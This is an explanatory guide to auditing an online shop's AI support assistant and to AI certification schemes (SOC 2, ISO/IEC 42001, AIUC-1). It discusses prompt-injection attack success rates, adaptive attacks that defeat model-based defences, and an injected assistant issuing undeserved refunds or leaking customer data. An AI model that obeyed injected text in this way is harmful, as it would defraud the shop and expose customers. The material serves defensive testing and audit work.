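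The same model can get different results in different settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. The host's test of its model in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant with a refund tool would resist attacks.

The auditor should also test the tools without the model. A short program can call the refund tool to request a refund of 51 euros, a refund on another customer's order, the same refund twice, and one more refund after the daily limit. Because ordinary code makes these decisions, it is enough to make a few of these calls and read the code.

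### Published results for current models

Developers now publish attack success rates for many of their models. The figures below come from reports on the developers' own publications by VentureBeat, TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*), Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*) and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

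| Model | Date | What the developer tested | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Attacks through a graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Direct and indirect injection | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect | TechRepublic |
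| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct and indirect injection | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect | Cross |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic and OpenAI used different attacks in different environments, and a rate per attempt means something different from a rate after 200 attempts. Unless OpenAI used the same attacks in August and October, the last two rows don't show that its models improved between those months. As TechRepublic points out, the percentages for GPT-5.6 also don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

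Indirect injection still appears to be the harder problem, at least in OpenAI's tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.87% chance of success per attempt would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Shared benchmarks make models easier to compare because every model faces the same test. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. But a very low rate on one benchmark doesn't mean a model is immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of longer business tasks, has recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other benchmark it knows of has done. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one confirmed success is enough to show that a weakness exists.

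Results also go out of date with each release. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in Anthropic's report on its November models. An auditor should look up the report for the exact version the host supplies. The shop can use such reports to choose two or three candidates, then run its own tickets against each with the real tools and permissions.

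### When nobody can remove the weakness

No known defence stops every prompt injection, so an auditor cannot justify stating that the assistant is secure against such attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests can never prove a defence robust, and that a good test is a serious but failed attempt to break it. The auditor can still report how often a described attacker succeeded with a described budget, and can establish what an attacker could do after taking control of the model, which is often more useful.

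Suppose an attacker can control every tool call the assistant makes. The refund tool has a daily limit of 1,000 euros, so the shop loses at most 3,000 euros in refunds even if nobody looks at the account over a three-day weekend. The tool's checks don't prevent all fraud, because they can show that a customer paid for a vase but not whether it arrived broken. But the auditor can verify the maximum loss without knowing how the attacker got control.

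This is better evidence than a low attack success rate when one success does serious harm and the attacker can easily try again. Leaks of customer data meet both conditions, so the shop limits record searches to the ticket writer's own data. Even after 5,000 attacks had failed, the shop could not rule out an 11% chance that someone who sends 200 tickets would cause a leak.

Experiments also favour controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to make more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences around a model that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not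 apply to harms such as an undeserved refund, which, unlike a leaked secret, involves no known text that code can search for.

Sometimes the attack success rate is the best evidence available. If an attacker makes the assistant draft false advice about returns, the text itself is harmful, and the shop can't remove the assistant's permission to write. The same problem arises wherever the assistant needs a dangerous permission to do its job. The auditor then has to rely on adaptive tests and on whoever reviews the output.

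Restrictions on actions also need testing against attackers, especially when they involve more than a fixed limit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) states that nobody yet knows whether systems that check an agent's proposed actions against a policy would withstand a strong attacker who optimises against them. It proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy, and the testers also measure how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks a person for approval.

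The auditor could also test the shop's approvers by mixing 60 fraudulent requests for refunds above 50 euros into the normal queue over several weeks. If the staff approve none of them, the upper bound on their error rate is about 5%. A story that gets past the assistant may also persuade a tired employee, so this rate shouldn't be multiplied by the assistant's error rate as if the two were independent. The 60 requests should therefore be ones that have already gotten past the assistant.

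## Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

Attack tests show how the assistant behaved during testing, but many of the shop's requirements apply all year. For example, staff must log each change to the prompt and retest the assistant after the host replaces the model. To check these requirements, an auditor has to read records, question people and inspect the live software, then decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

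### From the opening meeting to the report

Suppose the shop hires an audit firm in November to check the assistant for the six months from May to October. The firm sends an experienced security auditor and a tester who knows how to attack language models.

At the opening meeting, the auditors and the shop confirm the scope, the period, the version of each requirement and the people who will answer questions. They also agree on what happens if the auditors find something dangerous during the audit, because the auditors shouldn't wait for the final report to raise a live leak of customer data.

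They also need a method. TS 104 216, the companion to EN 304 223, is meant to supply one, but there is no clear sign that ETSI has published it yet. It may be based on TS 103 701, ETSI's method for checking consumer devices such as cameras. There, the manufacturer declares which provisions it meets and describes how. The tester checks whether the description would satisfy each provision, then whether the device matches the description. Germany's cybersecurity agency says this makes test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. The approach would suit the shop's refund tool, but it would suit the model less well because nobody can fully describe what a language model will do. For now, the auditors and the shop have to write their own procedure for each requirement.

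The auditors start by reading the scope record, the threat model, policies, earlier test reports and the list of exceptions, mainly to find claims they can check. If a policy requires a second person to approve every prompt change, the auditors look for the changes and the approvals.

Next the auditors interview the people who do the work. People nearly always say yes when asked whether they follow the policy, so it is more useful to ask the employee who edits the prompt to open the last change and show how it went live. In this case the employee mentions something the auditors would not have found in any document: nobody is around to approve changes on Sundays, so an urgent edit sometimes goes straight into the live system.

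Auditors then inspect the configuration and code through a read-only account or by watching an engineer open the live system. A screenshot is weaker evidence because it may be old, cropped or taken from a test copy of the system.

The auditors choose which log entries to check, and they watch the shop's staff run the export so that nobody can leave rows out. They don't always need a sample. A short script can compare all 6,200 refunds with the order data, and one person can read every prompt change in an afternoon. Sampling is for evidence that needs human judgement when there is a lot of it, but small samples can miss problems. If 18 of 180 edits to help articles lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

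The tester also reruns part of the shop's attack tests to check its results. If the shop reported two successful attacks in 1,000 malicious tickets and the tester gets nine in 200, they probably tested different systems, and the auditors have to find out which one customers use.

Finally, the auditors send the shop their draft findings, each with the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. The shop can correct facts and supply records that the auditors missed, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate a verdict. If the auditors drop a finding from the final report, their files should show what new evidence led them to drop it. The shop then replies to each remaining finding with a cause, a fix and a deadline, and the auditors come back to check the fixes.

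### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest, using the rule that a person must approve refunds above 50 euros.

| Evidence | What it shows | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The shop intends to have the control | A rule that a manager approves large refunds | Nobody follows it |
| Interview | Staff know about the control | The manager demonstrates an approval | Other managers may work differently |
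| Configuration or code | The control exists now | The refund tool rejects large refunds without an approval | Someone may have switched it on last week |
| Records over a period | The control operated | Every large refund since May has an earlier approval | The manager may have approved them unread |
| Repeated test | The control works against the cases tested | The manager rejects fraudulent requests that the auditors planted | Other cases, or other months, may differ |

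The ranking of evidence depends on the question. A test in November, however good, can't show that the approval step was working in June, so the records from June are better evidence for that month. A single piece of contrary evidence can also outweigh all the evidence ranked above it. If one refund of 300 euros went out without approval, neither the policy nor the code can establish that the control always operated.

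The source of the evidence also matters. A payment record that auditors get directly from the bank is stronger evidence than the same record in a spreadsheet from the shop. Documents have probably become weaker evidence in the last few years, because anyone can use a language model to write a convincing policy, or minutes of a meeting that never took place, in under a minute. It is still hard to fake six months of refunds that match the bank's records.

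### A single date or a whole period

The two types of SOC 2 report are based on the difference between a configuration and a record. SOC 2 is an examination by an independent accountant under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the trade publication TechInformed's summary of the AICPA's description, it covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether a company had suitably designed controls in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months.

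Suppose the shop started requiring a second person's approval for prompt changes on 28 June. A Type I report dated 30 June could be entirely favourable, but a Type II report for January to June would have to account for nearly six months in which one employee could rewrite the assistant's instructions alone.

Even a Type II report covers a period that ends on a certain day. Companies often issue a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then, but they write it themselves, so it is a first-party statement, unlike the third-party report.

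Some controls never operate during the audit period. If the shop had no security incidents, the accountant can't test how it handles them and should say so in the report. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "no exceptions noted" could think the control had worked. The shop could get better evidence by staging an incident and timing the response.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses its own controls and describes them along with its system, and an accountant tests those against general criteria. Two companies with favourable reports may therefore have promised quite different things, and a company that runs an AI assistant may have no control for prompt injection in its report.

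AI makes the audit period harder to interpret because the model can change partway through. If an audit covers six months and the host replaced the model in July and September, records of who approved prompt changes can still support one conclusion about the whole period, but the auditors need separate attack results for each of the three models.

### Five verdicts on the support assistant

For five of the shop's requirements, the auditors' working table might look like this:

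| Requirement | Evidence sought | Evidence found | Verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record searches return only the ticket writer's data | Database permissions; tickets that ask for other people's records | The limit covers orders and accounts but not archived tickets; a test ticket retrieved another customer's complaint | Not met | Major |
| A person approves each refund before it goes out, with an exception up to 50 euros | Refund tool's code; all refunds in the period; the signed exception | All 412 larger refunds have an earlier approval; the daily limit blocked further small ones in a test | Met, with a justified exception | None |
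| A log records every change to the system prompt | Change log; prompts that the assistant actually sent to the host | The assistant used 61 different prompts, but the log has 60 | Not met | Minor |
| The shop repeats its security tests after every major update | Dates and version labels of updates and tests; a partial rerun | Tests followed both model changes within two days, and the rerun gave similar results | Met | None |
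| The shop assesses the host's security before renewing the contract | The assessment behind the July renewal | The host's SOC 2 Type II report, with no notes on it | Not met | Minor |

The host's ninety-page report covers a full year and contains a favourable opinion without exceptions, but that opinion does not apply to the programming interface that the assistant uses. The report's system description covers the host's chat website and leaves the interface out. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as limiting who holds the access keys, and nobody at the shop had compared that list with what the shop does.

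The terms "major" and "minor" come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one doesn't. The auditors here apply the same distinction to the assistant. The archive leak is major because any customer can cause it by sending a ticket, and one success exposes somebody's personal data. The unlogged prompt is minor because it was a harmless Sunday edit, one out of 61. If ten edits had bypassed the log, the auditors should call that major, since the shop could no longer claim to know what instructions its assistant had been following. Under the standard, several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can together amount to a major one.

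The word "shall" in a provision doesn't determine how a failure is graded. ETSI requires the check on the host and only recommends the prompt log, but the auditors graded both failures as minor. Another auditor might call the neglected check on the host major because the host receives every ticket. The report should also state that the missing log entry breaks the shop's own rule, not a mandatory provision of EN 304 223.

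The exception for small refunds is valid. The finance director, who doesn't run the assistant, signed it. It records why staff shouldn't have to approve every small refund, expires after six months, and relies on the refund tool's daily limit, which the auditors confirmed works. The auditors still don't confirm that the assistant meets AISVS Level 2, because a customer who saw that claim would reasonably assume that a person approves every payment.

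The shop blocks the search tool from the archive on the day it gets the draft. An engineer then finds that the tool had access because the shop added the archive in April, after the last review of permissions, and the search account can read every new table by default. The shop changes the default. To check the fix, the auditors repeat the original ticket and try some new ones, then have the engineer create an empty table and confirm that the search account can't open it.

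Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier has to verify that the audited organization has corrected any major nonconformity and acted on its cause before it grants a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept a plan to do so. If it can't verify the work on a major nonconformity within six months of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit.

### How the auditor affects the result

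A less capable team could have found nothing major in the same assistant. The permissions on orders and accounts were correct, and an auditor who knew only about access control might have stopped there. The tester found the archive by asking the assistant for things it shouldn't have. Under ISO 19011, the international guidance on auditing management systems, the members of an audit team should have the necessary competence between them, and technical experts should be added where the auditors lack it. ISO 19011 is only guidance, and nobody is certified for following it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is binding on certifiers that want accreditation, but it is a general standard and includes no test of whether an auditor can attack a language model.

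Access limits what even a good team can conclude. If the shop had offered only screenshots and a test copy without the archive, the auditors would have missed the leak. When a company refuses access, the report should name the requirements that the auditors couldn't judge and not count them as met.

The firm's independence is harder to check from outside. The AICPA requires accountants to be independent "in fact and appearance", TechInformed reports. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems and requires that someone who didn't take part in the audit decide whether to certify. Auditors under that standard also can't recommend specific solutions. This can frustrate a small shop that wants help fixing its archive, but an auditor who designed the fix would later have to judge it.

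The company under audit usually pays for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies this as a threat to impartiality and requires certifiers to show that commercial pressure doesn't sway them. A fixed fee, owed whatever the verdict, helps. A longer contract also helps, because an auditor that has to win the work again every year has more reason to please the client, although familiarity can also make auditors lenient.

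Referrals put a subtler pressure on auditors. Many companies prepare for SOC 2 with a software platform that collects their evidence and then recommends an accountant, who may depend on that platform for dozens of clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned in February 2026 that accountants' independence could be questioned if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform promises its clients favourable outcomes. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises companies to choose the auditor before the platform and to check the firm's licence, independence and peer review. Plante Moran, an accounting firm, sells these examinations, but its advice takes little effort to follow.

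### Delve and LiteLLM

Delve, an American start-up, sells one such platform, which helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In March 2026, a few weeks after the warning, an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former or current customer accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions itself and sending clients to audit firms that signed them without real checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The writer also alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened.

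In a SOC 2 report, the company under examination describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant must supply the tests, their results and the overall opinion. According to deepdelver, a leaked spreadsheet linked to 494 draft SOC 2 reports, some of which contained the test results and final opinion before the client had described its system.

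Of the drafts, 259 were Type II reports, and deepdelver found the same test results in all of them. For example, every one stated that the auditor couldn't test how the client announces significant changes to people and roles, because there had been none. A 95% chance of getting through the three-month period without such a change would be a generous estimate for a young, growing company. Even at that rate, the chance that all 259 clients did so would be less than one in 500,000, if they were independent of each other.

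Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, the company states that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that clients can bring their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to shared standards and auditors' templates, and describes its model minutes and policies as starting points that clients must edit. Some weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting automation that touches audit work. Kaushik also called the posts a smear campaign with fabricated claims, based on data that an attacker had stolen after buying the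 product under false pretences.

Shared templates can explain why two reports describe a firewall in the same words, but not why 259 companies would have identical test results. One innocent explanation is that the results were placeholders, which the auditors replaced after doing real tests. Delve's first reply fits this in one respect, since it places the draft before the auditor's testing. But that would mean the drafts contained favourable results before anyone had tested anything, and a busy auditor could simply have left them in. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would do much to settle the matter. Kaushik's own account describes the theft of Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet, but how the documents leaked doesn't affect whether they are genuine.

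The case became better known because of an attack on LiteLLM, reportedly one of Delve's customers. LiteLLM makes widely used software that passes an application's requests to more than 100 language models, and the shop's assistant may depend on a library of this kind. The company's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the work. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package, which searched users' machines for passwords and access keys and sent out what they found.

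*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the system that builds and releases LiteLLM's software. LiteLLM hadn't pinned the scanner to a known version, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

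The public evidence doesn't support the claim that a bad audit caused the breach, and nobody has shown that LiteLLM's own reports were false. Even an honest and thorough auditor might have missed the problem, because SOC 2 tests the controls a company lists, and LiteLLM may never have listed one on pinning its build tools. But an auditor who read the release configuration with an attacker in mind could have seen all three weaknesses. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek new certificates with another platform, Vanta, and independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* reports that the SOC 2 part is complete. This shows that LiteLLM wanted evidence its customers would trust, which it would have needed whether or not the old reports were sound.

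The dispute does show how little a customer can learn from the mere existence of a report. Delve claims more than 1,700 customers, whose own customers may have accepted a report without reading the tests. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally exposed. The AICPA has since told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to examine SOC 2 work more closely. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an AICPA vice-president complains that some firms rely too heavily on platforms and don't apply the professional judgement that the standards require.

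The shop could have protected itself from the malicious packages without knowing anything about LiteLLM's certificates. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users who stayed on an earlier version were unaffected, and so were those who ran the official container image, which pins its dependencies. An auditor can check for pinned versions in a few minutes. If the shop hadn't pinned the package, the auditor would need to know when the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital (2026) gives start and end times almost three hours apart. The auditor should use the longer period or, better still, follow LiteLLM's advice to check every installation made up to 16:00 UTC, when the packages were certain to be gone.

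### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Researchers can't tell from one disputed platform whether audits work in general. They would have to compare breaches at certified and uncertified companies, and there is little good evidence of this kind.

Some of the research instead measures how investors react to certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* examined 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose by a statistically significant amount relative to their expected level without the announcement. Investors evidently saw certification as good news, perhaps because they expected fewer breaches or more sales to customers who require a certificate.

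Pandey comes closer to the question in a thesis comparing certified and uncertified organisations, using 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing breaches, and LiteLLM's account of its own breach involves all three. But a sample of breaches can't give the rate of breaches, because it doesn't show how many comparable organisations are certified. Suppose 12 of the 40 organisations had held a certificate. If 60% of comparable organisations are certified, certificates look protective, but if only 10% are, certified organisations were breached more often than the rest.

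A better study would follow similar companies with and without certificates for several years. If 2% of uncertified companies and 1% of certified ones had a serious breach each year, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also have to account for the fact that companies choose whether to get certified. Those that do may already have cared more about security, which would make certificates look more effective than they are. They may also hold more valuable data, attract more attackers and notice more of their breaches, which would make certificates look less effective. Cyber insurers are probably best placed to do this study, since they know which clients hold certificates and which later file claims.

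## Obtaining and reading a certificate

A business customer can't repeat the auditors' work before signing a contract, so the shop might want a certificate to show the customer. The available certificates cover very different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, while AIUC-1 covers a single AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI starts with a company's own answers to a questionnaire, and HITRUST adds AI requirements to a general security assessment.

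### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. To conform, an organisation has to define which of its activities the system covers, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls on matters such as data and suppliers. The organisation records which of these controls it uses, and why it left out the others, in a "statement of applicability".

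Certification takes two audits. In the first, the certifier reads the shop's policies, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and checks whether the shop is ready for the second. If the shop has never audited itself, it probably isn't ready. In the second, the auditors interview staff and examine records to find out whether people follow the management system. They might pick the host's September model change and ask who assessed the risk, what the retest found and who decided to keep the assistant running.

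The certificate then runs on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. These audits are shorter than the original one and sample parts of the system. The certifier has to reassess the whole system before the three years are up.

Anyone can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it matters who has accredited the certifier. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for certifiers in addition to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (IEC, 2025). BSI (2025), the British standards body, says auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against these requirements. In the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation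 body, NABCB, the certifier fills in one column of a checklist and NABCB's assessors complete the rest.

The American audit firm Sensiba reports that ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Certificates issued before then still have some value because ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required competent auditors, but a buyer can reasonably ask whether the accreditation body has since checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

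Even a well-run audit of this kind gives little evidence of whether a model resists attack. The certifier doesn't attack the model, and the standard sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. Suppose the shop's own tests find that one malicious ticket in ten gets an undeserved refund. The management system has arguably still worked as intended if the shop records the result, its managers accept the risk because of the daily refund limit, and somebody reviews that decision on schedule. Sensiba says the standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how severely the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 and gains when a customer buys an AIUC-1 audit, but its description is fair.

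The certificate may also cover the wrong part of the company. Organisations can get certified whether they provide, develop or use AI systems. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for its use of AI in recruitment while selling a support assistant that the certifier never assessed.

### AIUC-1 certifies one agent

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. When the company launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described its goal as building the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure that companies need to adopt AI agents. A year later, AIUC sent the full list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. That submission, *Response to Consultation*, lists 51 requirements as in force in the release of 15 July 2026, divided into six groups.

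| Group | Requirements | One that matters to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | A005: prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | B001: have a third party test resistance to adversarial inputs |
| Safety | 12 | C002: test internally before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | D003: restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | E004: name a person who approves each important kind of change |
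| Society | 2 | F001: prevent misuse of the agent for cyberattacks |

Each requirement has one or more controls. Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional. AIUC generally uses "should" for core controls and "may" for supplementary ones, so "should" is stronger here than in ETSI's standard.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company seeking certification would show that its software authorises and validates each tool call (D003.1), limits the rate or value of transactions (D003.2) and records the calls (D003.3). A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope (D004.1). Human approval (D003.4) is only a supplementary control, so the shop's assistant could meet AIUC-1 without an exception even though nobody approves small refunds. On a strict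 reading of OWASP's AISVS, that lack of approval made the assistant fail the lowest level.

Some entire requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and letting users intervene in real time (C009). A buyer who assumes that someone reviews a certified agent's riskiest answers could therefore be wrong.

### How a company gets AIUC-1

Outside audit firms accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor writes the final report and sends it to AIUC. An audit firm may assess only some of the controls. For example, BSI audits the operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

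The first step is to agree on the scope, which affects how much the company has to prove. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that a customer-service agent with access to sensitive data must meet more controls than an internal agent with very limited access. AIUC's own team then works with the company to find gaps and helps fix them, including by updating policies and developing missing safeguards, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, one of the audit firms. AIUC attacks the agent only after these fixes, and the auditor then completes the audit. Most companies need four to ten weeks.

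AIUC tests the production system for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and invented answers. ElevenLabs reports that its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which it says confirmed their robustness, but it gives no failure rate, and the number of tests is no substitute. With an average of about 417 tests per category, even an agent that passed every test in a category would have a 95% upper bound of about 0.7% on its failure rate, assuming the tests are independent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many variations on the same kinds of attack, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

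The published requirements don't set a maximum acceptable attack success rate either. They require the company to record the outcomes, assign someone to fix each weakness and track the fixes. A buyer therefore can't infer the attack success rate from the certificate and has to find it in the report.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months. This is an advantage over annual surveillance for a product whose model may change several times a year. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says AIUC has published no procedure for repairs or a grace period when an agent fails a retest, and advises companies to ask their auditor about this before they start.

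AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks much sooner than ISO can, but some parts of the standard are still out of date. The July 2026 release suggests using the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks to plan tests, although AIUC's list of sources gives the 2025 edition.

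### What the public can learn about Fin

Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, does much the same job as the shop's assistant. Intercom has announced that it holds AIUC-1 certification and describes quarterly adversarial tests across more than a thousand risk scenarios. The announcement doesn't name the auditor or give any results.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* gives the date as 11 January 2026 and the version as "v1.0". The version number doesn't identify the requirements, because AIUC changes them every quarter. It is also unclear who did the audit. AIUC's first accredited auditor was Schellman (2026), which announced its accreditation on 3 February, 23 days after the date in the registry. Schellman may have done the audit before the announcement, or another firm may have done it under an earlier arrangement. A customer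 could find out by asking Intercom who signed the report.

If the certificate dates from 11 January, AIUC should have retested Fin by about April and again by about July. Neither the registry nor the announcement includes retest results.

It is also hard to know what AIUC tested. Fin switches automatically between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Intercom, and an attack that fails against one may work against another. Customers can also write their own multi-step procedures for Fin and connect it to their own systems, so two customers may have agents that can do very different things. AIUC may well have tested all the models and a range of procedures. Readers should be able to find this in the audit report, but not from a badge on a website.

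Intercom's guide for buyers, Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, warns that the certificate alone is incomplete. It advises buyers to ask for the report and check which product was certified, which version of the standard was used and what the test results were. Intercom also offers compliance documents through its trust centre, so a serious customer can probably learn much more than the public.

Intercom also has an AI certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, and more is public about its certifier. Intercom's *Building trust through responsible AI* names Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as the body that accredited Schellman. Schellman also performs AIUC-1 audits, but ANAB's accreditation doesn't cover them because AIUC accredits auditors for those itself.

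### Should the tester also sell the insurance?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants meet the requirements, runs test attacks on their AI agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Zeltser, a security executive, compares this to credit ratings in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step of AIUC's process.

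AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. If so, AIUC would differ in an important way from credit rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate buyers of the bonds they overrated. It would also have a reason to be strict that ordinary certifiers lack, since they don't normally pay when a certified client has a breach.

It is unclear how large AIUC's losses would be. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an intermediary, not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner company pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how the policies perform.

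In a made-up example, AIUC earns more by certifying a weak agent than by refusing it. Suppose a company pays an annual premium of 100,000 dollars, and AIUC gets 15% of it plus a fifth of the insurer's profit. Certifying the weak agent adds a 5% chance of a claim for 1 million dollars. This raises the insurer's expected claims by 50,000 dollars but lowers AIUC's expected share of the profit by at most 10,000 dollars. Refusing the certificate would cost AIUC 15,000 dollars in commission, plus any certification fee.

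The actual terms could reverse that result, and a one-year calculation leaves out AIUC's strongest motive. An insurer that keeps paying for badly tested agents will raise its prices or end the partnership, and AIUC could then lose its whole insurance business. The founders' reply is therefore more convincing over five years than over one, but a young company that needs customers may not plan that far ahead.

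The incentive also works only for harm that leads to a claim. If an agent leaks a customer's address and nobody traces the leak to the agent, AIUC loses nothing. Companies buy the insurance separately, so AIUC may have certified some agents without insuring them. An insurer can also reduce its losses without making agents safer, by excluding certain kinds of harm or capping what it pays.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would rely more heavily on insurance. It argues that AI developers shouldn't pick their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would have insurers assess risk with their own capital at stake. If Mindgard's description is right, most of the capital behind AIUC's assessments belongs to its partner. The partner would then have more reason than AIUC to want strict tests, so it would help to know whether the partner checks AIUC's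 work.

AIUC's help with repairs is probably a more immediate problem than the insurance, because its staff may test safeguards they helped to develop. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans consultancy to prevent this kind of conflict. The outside auditors are a partial check, since they examine production code, configuration and logs. But they depend on AIUC for their accreditation, and AIUC runs the attack tests and makes the final decision itself.

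The critics are right about the structure, and AIUC's reply only partly answers them. This doesn't mean that AIUC has certified unsafe agents, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard reports a case where it did. AIUC could settle much of the argument by publishing each certified agent's failure rates, the share of applicants it turns down and the claims on insured agents. It could go further by handing either the tests or the final decision to an independent body.

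In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 itself carries this risk, because a weakness that AIUC's tests miss could be present in every agent it certifies.

### STAR for AI and HITRUST

STAR for AI is part of the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of suppliers. At Level 1, a company answers yes-or-no questions about the controls in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. No outsider audits these first-party answers, though a supplier that gives false answers in public takes some risk. The answers are useful for preparing questions for a supplier, but they aren't independent evidence. Intercom last renewed its answers on 21 July 2026. Its registry page also lists its AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as "partner entries",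 which a hurried reader could mistake for findings by the Alliance.

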